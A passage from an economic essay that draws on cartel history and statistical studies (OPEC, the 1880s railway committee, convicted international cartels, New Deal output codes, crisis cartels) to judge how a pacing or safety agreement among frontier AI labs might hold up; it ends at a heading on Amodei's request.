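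*The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan 2014) compares OPEC's quotas with its monthly production from 1982 to 2009. OPEC as a whole overproduced 96% of the time. Its nine main members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10%, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009. When a member stayed within its quota, the cause was often a strike or an accident.

Overproduction alone doesn't prove that the quotas were useless. Michael Levi, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that OPEC could allow for cheating by setting quotas below the output it wanted. Even then, members should pump less when their quotas fall, but Colgan found that changes in quotas explained at most 1.8% of the monthly changes in the nine members' output. Countries also increased production about as fast in the five years after joining OPEC as in the five years before.

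Colgan then compared how quickly 42 countries used up their reserves. OPEC members were slower, but countries with a lot of oil per person can usually cover their spending without pumping at full capacity, whether or not they belong to OPEC. Once he allowed for this and for factors such as war and investment risk, membership made no significant difference.

Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2019), in *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, found evidence that OPEC did restrain production. They studied costs at 13,248 oil fields from 1970 to 2014. In a competitive market, producers would drain the cheapest fields first. A barrel cost about $3 to produce at Ghawar, Saudi Arabia's largest field, compared with $12 off Norway and $24 in North Dakota's shale. Yet in 2014 OPEC countries had enough reserves for 19 years at that year's output, compared with 10 years elsewhere,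 so much cheap oil stayed in the ground while other producers pumped expensive oil.

Asker and colleagues put the cost of using the wrong fields at $744 billion. They attributed 14% to 22% of that, or roughly $105 billion to $163 billion, to market power. The rest came from other causes, which probably include taxes, politics and wars.

The two studies reach different conclusions partly because Colgan tested whether belonging to OPEC changes how much oil a country produces, while Asker and colleagues measured how far production departed from the cheapest pattern, without trying to model how the cartel works. If Saudi Arabia held back oil for its own reasons, Asker and colleagues would count that as market power, but Colgan would not count it as an effect of OPEC.

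Colgan's own estimates are consistent with this explanation. The Saudi effect was more than twice as large as the effect for other members, though it narrowly missed the usual standards of statistical significance. Asker and colleagues also report that Nigeria, another member, had only 10 years of reserves, the same as the average outside OPEC. So the restraint was probably real, but a few rich Gulf producers may have accounted for most of it, and the quotas may have contributed little.

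Colgan's quota data end before Russia joined the arrangement, and the record since then looks better. Argus' *Opec+ aims to reverse output falls in 2025* (2025) estimates that members with targets cut their output by 3.1 million barrels a day over 2023 and 2024, about 3% of world supply. In December 2024 the group was only 23,000 barrels a day over target, according to S&P Global's *OPEC trims crude output in Dec* (2025). But this was because a shortfall of 260,000 among OPEC's allies offset most of the 283,000 excess from the nine OPEC members with quotas.

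The effect on prices was modest. Quint and Venditti estimate that oil would have been about $4 a barrel cheaper between January 2017 and January 2020 without the cuts, generously assuming that the agreement caused the whole drop in members' output. Even so, the higher price brought Saudi Arabia and Russia about $8–10 billion a year in extra export revenue. Montant (2025), in *The effectiveness of OPEC and OPEC+ from 2009 to 2024*, found more influence on the price in 2017–2022 than in 2009–2016, when coordination was ineffective. He also linked countries' incentive to comply to how far ahead they look, which the discount factor measures in theory.

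### Three price wars

Saudi Arabia has usually been the only member with enough spare capacity to flood the market. It raised output sharply in three major price wars.

| Price war | Price before, per barrel | Low point | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | About $30 | About $10 | New quotas in December 1986 |
| 2014–16 | Just under $80 | Under $30 | Joint cuts with Russia and others, agreed in late 2016 |
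| March–April 2020 | About $50 | Under $20 | Record cuts of 9.7 million barrels a day, from May |

The first episode came closest to reversion. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia tried to hold up the price by cutting its own output, while other members exceeded their quotas and producers outside OPEC expanded. Asker and colleagues show that OPEC's share of world production, once around 48%, fell to 29.2% in 1985. Saudi output dropped from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 3 million. The kingdom then gave up defending the price and roughly doubled its production. By then it had tolerated the cheating for years, and it was also competing for customers with countries that had no agreement with it.

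The second price war was a response to fast-growing American shale output rather than to a member's cheating. In November 2014, OPEC decided not to cut production to make room for shale, and Saudi Arabia raised its output by about a million barrels a day over the next two years. Many shale companies cut their costs and survived, and OPEC eventually recruited Russia to share the production cuts.

In March 2020, as the pandemic destroyed demand for oil, Saudi Arabia proposed deeper production cuts. Russia refused, arguing that American producers would gain the most from them. Saudi Arabia responded by raising output from under 10 million barrels a day to about 12 million. The standoff lasted just over a month and worsened the glut, but the pandemic would have pushed prices down anyway, so the table doesn't isolate the cost of the price war.

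OPEC's members had a fairly good idea of how much oil each of them was pumping, unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model. They fought over who should cut production, much as ADM had fought for a share of the lysine market.

Each price war ended in a new agreement, but members continued to overproduce. Colgan found nearly constant cheating over a period that fell mostly after 1986. Venezuela alone exceeded its quota by almost a million barrels a day in the 1990s, according to the *Handbook of OPEC and the Global Energy Order*.

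In 2025 OPEC+ took the milder step of raising its members' quotas. An analyst writing in Semafor's *OPEC+ stays the course, defying market expectations* called this a warning shot to Russia, Kazakhstan and Iraq, which had repeatedly exceeded theirs. It was an odd punishment, because raising an offender's quota also makes some of its extra oil legitimate.

### Promising to pump less later

Since 2020, OPEC+ has asked overproducers to make up for their excess by pumping below quota in later months. For example, a country with a quota of 1.5 million barrels a day that pumps 1.6 million for ten months would submit a schedule for pumping 1.4 million for the next ten.

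Reports often add up the monthly excesses, so they would say this country owes "a million barrels a day" even though it never exceeded its quota by more than 100,000. Semafor presumably did this to get more than 3 million barrels a day for Russia, Kazakhstan and Iraq together, since its own figures show that Kazakhstan, the country furthest over its target, exceeded it by only 126,000.

Compensation schedules are a weaker deterrent than the compensation sales in the lysine agreement, because a country that overproduces doesn't have to pay anyone. If the oil price is the same when it overproduces and when it later cuts output to compensate, it earns as much in total as if it had complied, and it gets some of the money earlier. It can also ask for more time to make the cuts.

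Members have kept these promises only in part. In May 2025, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and Russia were making compensation cuts, according to Nairametrics' *OPEC output falls short in May as members cut oil* (2025). But Kazakhstan continued to pump well above its quota, and the eight countries in the agreement were still almost 400,000 barrels a day over target. PE Media Network's *OPEC nears output targets amid unsolved riddles* estimates that Iraq pumped 4.29 million barrels a day that October. Its ordinary quota was 4.24 million, and it should have pumped less than that to make up for earlier overproduction.

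By June 2026, OPEC+ had extended the compensation period to the end of the year, according to the news agency ANI's *OPEC+ Nations Increase Oil Output by 188,000 bpd in July* (2026).

### Quotas during the Iran war

The seven countries that still adjusted their output together had the following targets for November 2026, in millions of barrels a day: Saudi Arabia 10.5, Russia 9.9, Iraq 4.4, Kuwait 2.7, Kazakhstan 1.6, Algeria 1 and Oman 0.8 (Enerdata, *OPEC+ keeps November 2026 production targets unchanged amid supply disruptions*, 2026). They kept the same targets for December.

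Compliance figures for 2026 are a poor measure of willingness to comply, because the Gulf members that produced less than their targets were in no position to exceed them. The war between the United States and Iran began in February, and Iran has effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reports that most Gulf members were pumping well below their targets in November. Saudi Arabia had averaged only 6.2 million barrels a day in August, its lowest monthly figure since 1990.

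The United Arab Emirates left OPEC+ in May, reducing it to 21 countries. Members were also arguing about capacity. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the consultants' preliminary findings put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq and Kazakhstan both objected that their figures were too low. Iraq wanted a quota of 5.9 million, according to The National's *Iraq considers suspending Opec membership* (2026), which was a million more than the consultants estimated it could produce.

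Iraq's objections held up the consultants' review at the ministers' meeting on 29 November. OPEC+ postponed using it until a meeting planned for June 2027 and, unusually, published no list of quotas for the coming year. Delegates said the existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter. The next day Reuters reported that Iraq was considering suspending its OPEC membership, which its oil ministry denied (Lee 2026, *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment*). Iraq did not accept the review's result even though the consultants sold no oil and had no quota to defend.

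### Why visible breaches go unpunished

A member that pumps 100,000 barrels a day over its quota when oil costs $70 a barrel would take in an extra $7 million a day. If a producer that exports 7 million barrels a day starts a price war to punish it and the price falls by $10, that producer would lose $70 million a day on its existing sales. It would earn some of that back by selling extra barrels, but complaining would still usually cost less. A price war would also lose money for the members that kept to their quotas.

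A government may also find it hard to comply. Kazakhstan's overproduction followed the expansion of Tengiz, a field run by a Chevron-led group. If the field's owners have spent years paying for an expansion, a minister can't easily tell them to leave the oil in the ground.

OPEC's members could see most breaches within weeks but usually took no serious action against them. The verification that Anthropic wants before it would pause might let AI labs detect one another's breaches similarly well. Labs would still need to agree, before anyone cheats, on a response that hurts the offender more than the lab that carries it out.

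OPEC's record can't show whether private firms would respond to breaches more or less readily than governments do, partly because its members have reasons to belong that have nothing to do with oil prices. Colgan found that membership was associated with diplomatic representation from about nine additional countries, and he thinks OPEC works mainly as a political club. Its long survival is therefore poor evidence that its quotas work. Firms in an illegal cartel gain no such diplomatic benefit and risk heavy fines, so they have much less reason to stay if it isn't raising their profits. Governments also have to balance budgets and keep allies, and may tolerate a neighbour's overproduction for reasons that no company would share.

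## Statistical studies of cartel survival, applied to frontier AI

OPEC alone can't show which features usually help a cartel last. Economists have looked for those features in the weekly records of an American railway cartel from the 1880s and in samples of dozens of cartels from many industries.

### Telling a price war from a slow week

The Joint Executive Committee was a group of railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. American law did not yet forbid such agreements, so the committee could openly set a rate and give each railway a share of the traffic. The *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* published its figures every week. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports that the official rate averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds of grain but ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents.

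A low rate didn't necessarily mean that the railways were in a price war. Ships on the Great Lakes also carried grain east, and the trip by lake and canal cost only about 15 cents. Ice closed that route from November to late April. When the ice melted, the railways lost traffic to the ships and had reason to cut their rate even if nobody had cheated.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, got around this problem by estimating demand and pricing together. In simplified form, his pricing rule is:

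price = marginal cost ÷ (1 + θ/η)

Marginal cost is the cost of carrying one more ton. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage change in traffic when the price rises by 1%, and is negative. θ measures how far the railways acted as one, from 0 under perfect competition to 1 for a monopoly. If η is −2 and θ is 0.5, the price is a third above marginal cost. If θ falls to 0.1, the price is only about 5% above marginal cost.

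Nobody can observe θ directly. Porter assumed that θ switched between a high and a low value, and estimated which value better explained each week's price and traffic. He controlled for the opening of the lakes to shipping, for new lines, and for railways that entered or left. He rejected the hypothesis that shifts in demand and costs alone explained the changes in price.

Porter estimated that the railways cooperated in 246 of the 328 weeks between January 1880 and April 1886 and fought in the other 82. Trade press reports from the time suggest only 203 weeks of cooperation. The two counts differ most in 1885 and early 1886, when the press reported trouble in many weeks that Porter counted as cooperative. Some of that cheating may have been too small to move the price, or his method may have missed some real breakdowns.

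### What set off the price wars

Green and Porter's model predicts that price wars follow unexpected falls in demand, which members can't tell apart from cheating. In Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner's theory, by contrast, an agreement is most fragile when demand is high but about to fall, because a member can then gain a lot by cheating and has less to lose later.

Ellison (1994) tested both theories on the railway data. He also checked whether price wars began after signs that a particular railway had cheated, much as Stigler would have expected. Three of his four measures identified railways with an unusually large share of the traffic, and the fourth identified those with an unusually small share. One measure compared each railway's share with its average over the previous 12 weeks. Ellison found little evidence that any of these signs set off a price war. He found that random shocks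 to demand did, although he claimed only "some support" for Green and Porter.

Mariuzzo and Walsh later measured the shocks more directly, using grain prices from the *New York Times*. They compared the prices traders expected in New York with the prices they got, and found that differences between the two triggered the unstable periods. The railways seemed to cope better with seasonal changes. But Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, show that in theory the railways couldn't have sustained the full monopoly price in winter, because they knew that the lakes would open and reduce the profits at stake.

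These results fit Green and Porter's prediction that price wars start with bad luck, but they don't confirm the prediction that nobody cheats. New entrants may also explain some of the price wars. The Chicago and Atlantic Railway entered the business in mid-1883, and 45 of Porter's 82 weeks of price war fell in 1884 and 1885. A newcomer may fight for a bigger market share, as ADM did in lysine. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein studied the records of the bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914 and found that its price wars had several causes, only some of which matched the model.

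The committee provides the best statistical evidence for price wars as a way of holding a cartel together, but it was also an unusually weak cartel. In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow called it the least stable of the 19 industries in their case studies. Its agreements lasted 1.7 years on average, compared with five years for railways in the South.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow's survey also covered nine larger samples, in which the average life of a cartel ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. In their case studies, the average was 14 years but the median was six. A few very long-lived cartels raised the average, including the De Beers diamond cartel, which went a century without a breakdown.

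These figures depend on how researchers count. If a cartel breaks down and forms again, they could count it as one long cartel or two short ones, and sometimes even the members disagree about which it was. The organic peroxide producers fell out around 1992. Akzo and another producer thought one cartel had ended and another had begun, while a third thought the old agreement had worked badly for a while.

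Cartels are not especially fragile by business standards. Levenstein and Suslow cite a study in which 61.5% of new American firms left their industry within five years and almost 80% within ten.

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) uses a more detailed sample of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven and a range from one to 29. About 40% were in chemicals, and none sold consumer goods.

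| How the cartel ended | Number of cartels | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation based on whistleblowers or other sources | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member applied for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Evidence from another cartel case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Only six cartels ended mainly because members cheated. Many others, such as the Sugar Institute's refiners, continued for years despite some cheating. But some cartels that ended with amnesty applications may already have been failing economically. Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, confessed to a cartel in methionine, a feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on the price because Monsanto, which had not joined, was growing fast with a new liquid version. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention its cartel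 in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Levenstein and Suslow therefore count an amnesty application as a collapse from within.

### Which features helped

To compare cartels of different ages, Levenstein and Suslow used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a cartel that has lasted until now will end this year:

risk this year = baseline risk at that age × e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

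Each x is a feature of the cartel, such as whether it had a compensation scheme, and each β measures that feature's effect. If x is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it isn't, the feature multiplies the risk by e^β. Levenstein and Suslow estimated the risk of collapse separately from the risk that the authorities would break up the cartel.

| Feature | How common | Effect on risk of collapse | Effect on risk of break-up by authorities |
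|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 33% of cartels | × 0.14 | Not reported |
| Active trade association | 31% of cartels | × 0.22 | × 2.52 |
| Punished a member | 19% of cartels | × 4.11 | × 0.39 |
| Assigned shares, regions or customers | 80% of cartels | No clear effect | × 0.23 |
| A member couldn't cover its interest payments | 4% of yearly observations | × 3.41 | Not reported |

The average risk of collapse in the sample was about 5% a year. For a cartel with that risk, a compensation scheme would cut it to about 0.7%, and carrying out a punishment would raise it to about 20%.

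The estimate for compensation is probably too favourable. Levenstein and Suslow recorded a feature as present if the cartel had it at any point in its life, and a cartel that lasts 15 years has more time to set up a compensation scheme than one that lasts two. Members that trust one another may also be more willing to agree on such a scheme.

That problem with timing can't explain the result for punishment, because long-lived cartels also had more time to punish someone. More likely, punishment is a symptom of deeper disputes. When the pipe maker Løgstør refused the terms that ABB, the industry leader, had proposed, prices in major markets fell by 20%. Threats may still have deterred cheating in cartels that never had to carry them out, and Levenstein and Suslow think almost every cartel relied on such threats.

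Monitoring had no significant effect, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. About 79% of the cartels exchanged sales information, which left relatively few for comparison, and those may have been in markets where members could already see enough without it.

According to the paper's text, cartels that tried to keep outsiders from entering or expanding were somewhat less likely to break up. But its estimates associate these efforts with about twice the risk of collapse, although most are not statistically significant. Cartels may have taken such steps when they were already losing ground to outsiders.

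### Members, money and newcomers

The number of members had no clear effect on stability among the 81 cartels, which had between two and 35 members, although theory predicts that large cartels are less stable. In an older American sample, 64% of the cartels with more than ten members lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of the smaller ones. Large cartels often relied on trade associations, which may have made up for the disadvantage of size. Very small groups may also collude without an explicit agreement and so never appear in the data.

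The evidence on patience is mixed. The ordinary market interest rate made no difference among the 81 cartels, but having a member in serious financial trouble did. That result rests on only about 20 yearly observations. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study of more than 500 American cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

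Debt may have weakened the railway cartel too. *The JEC Revisited* compares it with a cartel of express delivery companies that had no breakdowns in the same period. The railways carried heavy debts, while all the express companies were creditors. An indebted firm has payments to make this year, so it values quick profits more. But other differences between the two cartels could also explain why only one broke down.

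Changes in demand seem to matter most when they are large or unexpected. Ordinary recessions had no clear effect on the 81 cartels, but the Depression and the Second World War dominated the results for older samples. Very fast growth can also undermine collusion, because it makes the future harder to predict and attracts newcomers. In a study of 151 British industries, described in the 2006 survey, collusion was most likely where demand grew moderately.

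Entry by outsiders and disputes over terms were the most frequent causes of cartel failure in the 2006 survey. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up their agreement the next year. Entry usually becomes a bigger problem over time, because outsiders have longer to respond to the high price. Disputes over terms, however, sometimes become easier to resolve with practice. Swedish brewers spent a decade on mostly unsuccessful negotiations before forming a cartel in 1894, and the one they formed in 1906 lasted 50 years.

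### The cartels nobody caught

Most published estimates put the share of cartels that authorities uncover at between 10% and 33%, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. Samples of detected cartels may miss those that fail within months, before attracting attention, which would make the average lifespan too long. They may also miss cartels that run smoothly for decades, which would make it too short.

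Among the 81 convicted cartels, the authorities were much less likely to break up those that assigned shares, regions or customers, so such arrangements are probably even more common among cartels that nobody has caught. Cartels that used trade associations were more likely to be broken up, perhaps because the associations left more records, so the sample may overstate how often cartels use them.

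Enforcement also changes which cartels researchers see. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang argue that when authorities become stricter, the weakest cartels collapse at once. The cartels that authorities catch later are then older on average, even if no cartel has become more durable. This may be why the cartels that ended with an amnesty application had lasted more than ten years.

Leaving out unfinished cases can distort the results just as badly. In a sample of 71 interwar international agreements, the agreements lasted an average of 8.3 years, but the 28 that ended before the Second World War could interrupt them lasted an average of only 3.7.

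The results are also hard to apply to AI labs because every cartel in the 2010 sample was illegal and aimed to raise prices, while the labs might make a safety agreement in public. The hazard ratios can help identify which conditions to examine, but they are not a sound basis for calculating how long such an agreement would last.

### How frontier AI compares

New competitors look like a bigger problem for AI labs than they were for most of the vitamin makers. Connor's *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy* (2006) estimates that the vitamins cartels began with 93% of world production on average, and notes that a new plant took years to build. The labs' nearest outside competitors include developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three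 months behind the best public closed models in early December, and the best American one about six months behind. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

If the leading labs stopped and the others kept going at the same speed, the leaders could lose their advantage within a few months. But the others might also slow down if they progress partly by copying the leaders. An agreement on testing would be less vulnerable to entry, because it needn't hold anyone back for long.

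The labs' finances are also a concern. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Levenstein and Suslow's measure would probably class a company with such losses as unable to cover its interest. But they were trying to identify firms near bankruptcy, and OpenAI can keep operating as long as investors are willing to fund its growth.

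A slowdown could raise or lower that willingness. It would save money on training, which a company with large losses might welcome. But it could make investors doubt the growth they are paying for, and some costs would continue anyway. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) counts the future spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including data centre leases that run for up to 30 years. Like the railways' debts, these leases must be paid whether or not business is good. Alphabet can draw on its advertising business, so the labs probably differ a lot in how long they could afford to wait.

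The table sets these facts beside the other conditions. The last column is a judgment about a pacing agreement, not a statistical estimate.

| Condition | Evidence from cartels | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Effect on a pacing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of leading labs | No clear effect on survival | About five, though METR listed twelve companies with safety frameworks | Slightly helpful |
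| Similar products and costs | Theory points both ways, but unequal members argue over terms | Similar products, but very different funding and staff support for a slowdown | Harmful when setting terms |
| Growth | Moderate growth suits collusion best | OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in a year | Harmful |
| Frequency of sales | Small, frequent orders are easier to share out | Customers pay monthly or by use, but large training runs are far rarer | Harmful, because training is what matters |
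| Entry | A leading cause of failure | Best open-weight model about three months behind | Very harmful |
| Speed of innovation | Not among the features tested in the 2010 study | Anthropic put the doubling time for task length at about four months | Very harmful |
| Financial pressure | A member in distress raised the risk of collapse | OpenAI's adjusted loss exceeded its revenue | Probably harmful |
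| Repeated contact | Members of all 81 cartels met in person | Joint support for the July statement and a White House accord in September | Helpful |

The row on frequency of sales has different implications for different kinds of AI agreement. The electrical equipment makers of the 1950s could rotate small orders for switchgear among themselves every two weeks. They couldn't do this with turbine generators, because one order might equal a year's sales, so they had to keep talking. An agreement on AI subscriptions would cover many small sales, as with switchgear, but a pacing agreement would cover large training runs, which are more like turbine orders. A lab that broke it with one run could gain a lot before its rivals had another chance to respond.

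### If one secret advance gives a lasting lead

Innovation may be the hardest condition, because a lab that secretly trains a better model may keep its lead after its rivals find out. It might even use that model to build the next one.

The earlier formula for detection lags can include such a lead. As before, c is the profit from complying, d is the profit from undetected cheating, and δ is the discount factor. Now suppose that the cheat goes on earning a in every period after discovery because of its lead. If discovery takes k periods, cheating is worth [d(1 − δ^k) + aδ^k]/(1 − δ), and complying is worth c/(1 − δ). The agreement can hold only if:

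δ^k ≥ (d − c)/(d − a)

In the earlier example with d = 4c and δ = 0.95, members could tolerate a lag of five periods. If the lead is worth half as much as cooperation (a = c/2), they can tolerate only three. If it is worth as much as cooperation (a = c), the right-hand side is 1, and even a lag of one period is too long.

Even an uncertain lead can remove the deterrent. Suppose cheating has a one in ten chance of producing a permanent lead, and that the lead would be worth ten times as much per period as cooperation. The average profit per period after cheating, a, then equals the profit from cooperation, c, so the threat of renewed competition doesn't deter anyone who cares only about expected profit.

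Cartel cases provide little evidence about how likely such a lead is. Monsanto's liquid methionine shows that a better product can ruin a cartel, but Monsanto was an outsider that competed openly. In the graphite electrode cartel, Showa Denko withdrew a new electrode size when the other members complained. A lab would have much less reason to give up a model that had put it ahead of its rivals.

### The case that leads are short

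The gap between the best closed and open-weight models suggests that competitors can catch up quickly. If that continued, a lab that cheated would gain only a temporary lead. If the lead is as profitable after discovery as before, it has the same effect as a longer detection lag. With d = 4c and a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the lag and the remaining lead can together last up to five months before cheating becomes worthwhile. If rivals needed three months to catch up, they would have to discover the cheating within two months to deter it.

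Labs also expect to keep dealing with one another, so a lab that cheats could lose more than the pacing agreement. The others might stop sharing warnings about security threats with it, or exclude it from work on common standards. Levenstein and Suslow note in their 2006 survey that contact in several markets can, at least in theory, support cooperation, because a firm that cheats in one market can suffer in the others. If a breach cost a lab enough elsewhere, the value of a could fall below that of c, and the threat would work again.

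But the gap between public models is an imperfect guide to how long a secret lead would last, because it comes from a period when everyone was racing. A lab that had honestly paused would have to restart training before it could catch up, and its staff might have moved to other work. Public comparisons also leave out models that labs keep to themselves, such as the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The lead may also vary by skill. Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity suggests it might last six months. If it did, and stayed as valuable after discovery, even immediate detection would come too late under the same assumptions.

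## Output limits backed by governments, and the AI labs' request for a waiver

Members of a private cartel can do little to punish a member that cheats except stop cooperating, which also hurts them. A government can fine the cheat, seize its goods or jail its managers without hurting the members that kept their word. The American government and others have sometimes used such powers to enforce output limits. At other times they have only promised not to prosecute firms that set limits among themselves. AI labs have mainly asked for that promise.

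### Troops and "hot oil" in Texas

In October 1930 a driller named Columbus Joiner struck oil in East Texas. The field proved to be the largest American one found until then, and many small owners held land above it. Oil legally belonged to whoever pumped it, so each owner hurried to pump before the neighbours drained the reservoir. Crude sold for about a dollar a barrel in 1930, but by the summer of 1931 the price in East Texas was around ten cents.

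The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that also regulated oil, capped the field's output that spring and divided the total among the wells. Each well's share was called its allowable. Many owners ignored the limits, and in July a federal court struck them down because Texas law let the commission prevent physical waste but not prop up the price. In August Governor Ross Sterling, a founder of Humble Oil, declared martial law and sent the National Guard to shut the field. It reopened in September under new allowables. The Supreme Court later ruled that Sterling had no grounds for using troops this way, but by then the legislature had authorized the commission to set limits according to market demand.

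Hot oil was oil that producers pumped above their allowables. They moved it through hidden pipes or in trucks at night, and some fitted valves that were open when they looked closed. Inspectors could not watch thousands of wells. Small refineries near the field bought the cheap crude and sold the gasoline in other states, where Texas had no authority.

Only the federal government could stop shipments of hot oil, meaning oil produced above a state's limit, between states. A 1933 law let the president ban these shipments, but the Supreme Court struck the provision down in January 1935 because Congress had given the president no standard for using it. Within weeks, Congress replaced it with the Connally Hot Oil Act, which banned the shipments outright. Violators risked a $2,000 fine or six months in prison, and the government could seize the oil. Shippers in East Texas needed a certificate that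 their oil was legal, so inspectors could concentrate on pipelines, railways and refineries instead of every well.

The price returned to about a dollar in late 1933 and stayed near there for the rest of the decade. The Connally Act came too late to cause the recovery, but it probably helped the price hold. A 1932 tariff on imported oil also kept out foreign producers who might have undercut the limits.

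The system encouraged waste of its own. Each well had its own production quota, so an owner could get a larger total by drilling more wells. By the end of the decade the field had roughly 25,000, far more than it needed. Texas also exempted wells with very low output, which had many owners who could vote. The cuts therefore fell on the cheapest producers, while costly wells stayed in business.

### The industry codes of 1933–35

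The 1933 law, the National Industrial Recovery Act, covered much more than oil. It suspended antitrust law for any industry that adopted a "code of fair competition". Trade associations wrote most of the codes and negotiated them with a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA). Once the president signed a code, it bound every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed it. More than 500 industries adopted one.

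Every code had to set minimum wages and maximum hours. In return, businesses got limits on competition. Many codes banned sales below cost or made firms file their prices with the association, much as the Sugar Institute had done. The cotton textile code limited mills to two 40-hour shifts a week. This was easier to check than a quota in yards of cloth because anyone nearby could tell whether a mill was running at midnight.

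A committee called a code authority, usually made up of industry members, collected reports and handled complaints. It could refer serious cases to the NRA and the courts, and the courts could fine a firm up to $500 for each day of a violation. Firms that complied displayed a Blue Eagle emblem, and the government urged people to shop only where they saw it. In 1934 a Jersey City tailor named Jacob Maged went to jail under New Jersey's own version of the system for pressing a suit for 35 cents instead of 40.

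His case was famous partly because such punishments were rare. By the spring of 1934, firms in many industries were openly violating their codes. Jason Taylor and Peter Klein, in *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (2008), argue that firms complied at first because they expected the government and their customers to punish cheats, and stopped as they learned that neither usually did. Barbara Alexander, in *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries under the National Recovery Administration* (1997), puts more weight on differences in costs. A minimum price high enough to keep a high-cost firm in business gave its low-cost rivals a strong reason to charge less. These explanations are compatible, since weak enforcement matters most in industries where some members never liked the terms.

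Small firms complained that their large competitors had written the rules. A review board led by the lawyer Clarence Darrow agreed with them in 1934, although it worked in a hurry and the NRA disputed its findings. Economists still disagree about whether the codes hurt the wider economy. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian (2004) blame the codes and later labour policies for about 60% of the shortfall in American output during the recovery. Gauti Eggertsson (2012) argues that the same policies helped the economy by ending deflation.

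The Supreme Court ended the codes in May 1935, when it ruled unanimously for the Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. The government had prosecuted them for breaking the live poultry code, including by selling an unfit bird. The Court held that Congress could not give the president such open-ended power to approve codes, and that the Schechters' business was too local for federal regulation. The law was already due to expire three weeks later unless Congress renewed it.

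After the oil code ended, some companies continued a practice that had grown out of it. In 1935 and 1936, large refiners bought surplus gasoline from small ones to keep it from lowering the price. When prosecutors charged them, they argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 1940, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* It said that officials who "winked at" the programme could not make it legal, because only Congress could grant immunity. For the same reason, encouragement from the White House would not protect AI labs.

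### Agreed cuts in declining industries

A crisis cartel is an agreement among firms in a declining industry to close some of their capacity. When every plant is running at half capacity, each owner would rather wait for a rival to close first, and all of them may lose money for years. A joint plan can end the wait, and it is fairly easy to monitor because a demolished plant can't secretly start producing again.

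From 1953 to 1999, Japan allowed "depression cartels" if prices had fallen below average cost and many producers might otherwise have to close. The firms needed permission from the Fair Trade Commission, which could set a time limit. A separate law in 1978 had the industry ministry draw up plans for scrapping capacity in industries with longer-lasting problems. Shipbuilders, for example, had to cut theirs by about 35%. David Weinstein (1995), in *Evaluating Administrative Guidance and Cartels in Japan*, found that the authorised cartels had little effect on prices on average. This result is hard to interpret because firms formed these cartels when prices were already collapsing, so a cartel that slowed the fall might seem to have done nothing.

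The European Commission was willing to approve capacity cuts but not sales quotas. In 1978 it refused an agreement proposed by the main makers of synthetic fibres that included a share of deliveries for each producer. In 1984 it approved a revised plan to close nearly a fifth of their capacity by the end of 1985. The producers still had to compete for customers, and the Commission barred them from exchanging figures on their individual output and deliveries. They could therefore use the plan to check who had closed a plant but not who was selling too much.

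Irish beef processors tried something similar without prior approval. In 2002 the ten largest, with about 93% of the market, planned to cut the industry's capacity by a quarter. Some would leave and promise not to compete for two years, and those that stayed would pay them. Each remaining processor would owe €2 per animal up to its usual volume and €11 for each one above that. A processor that usually slaughtered 100,000 cattle and expanded to 110,000 would pay €200,000 on the first 100,000 and €110,000 on the extra 10,000.

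Like the payments in Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, that levy made growth expensive, which is why the EU's highest court objected to it. In 2008 the court ruled that the plan's object was to restrict competition, whatever the processors' motives. The processors could still try to prove that the benefits outweighed the harm, but they gave up in 2011.

Between the two cases, in 2004, the EU stopped granting individual exemptions, so firms now have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that AI labs have no EU authority to ask for permission to coordinate. The only comparable guidance the EU has written since then is about sustainability standards that competitors set together.

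### What Amodei asked for

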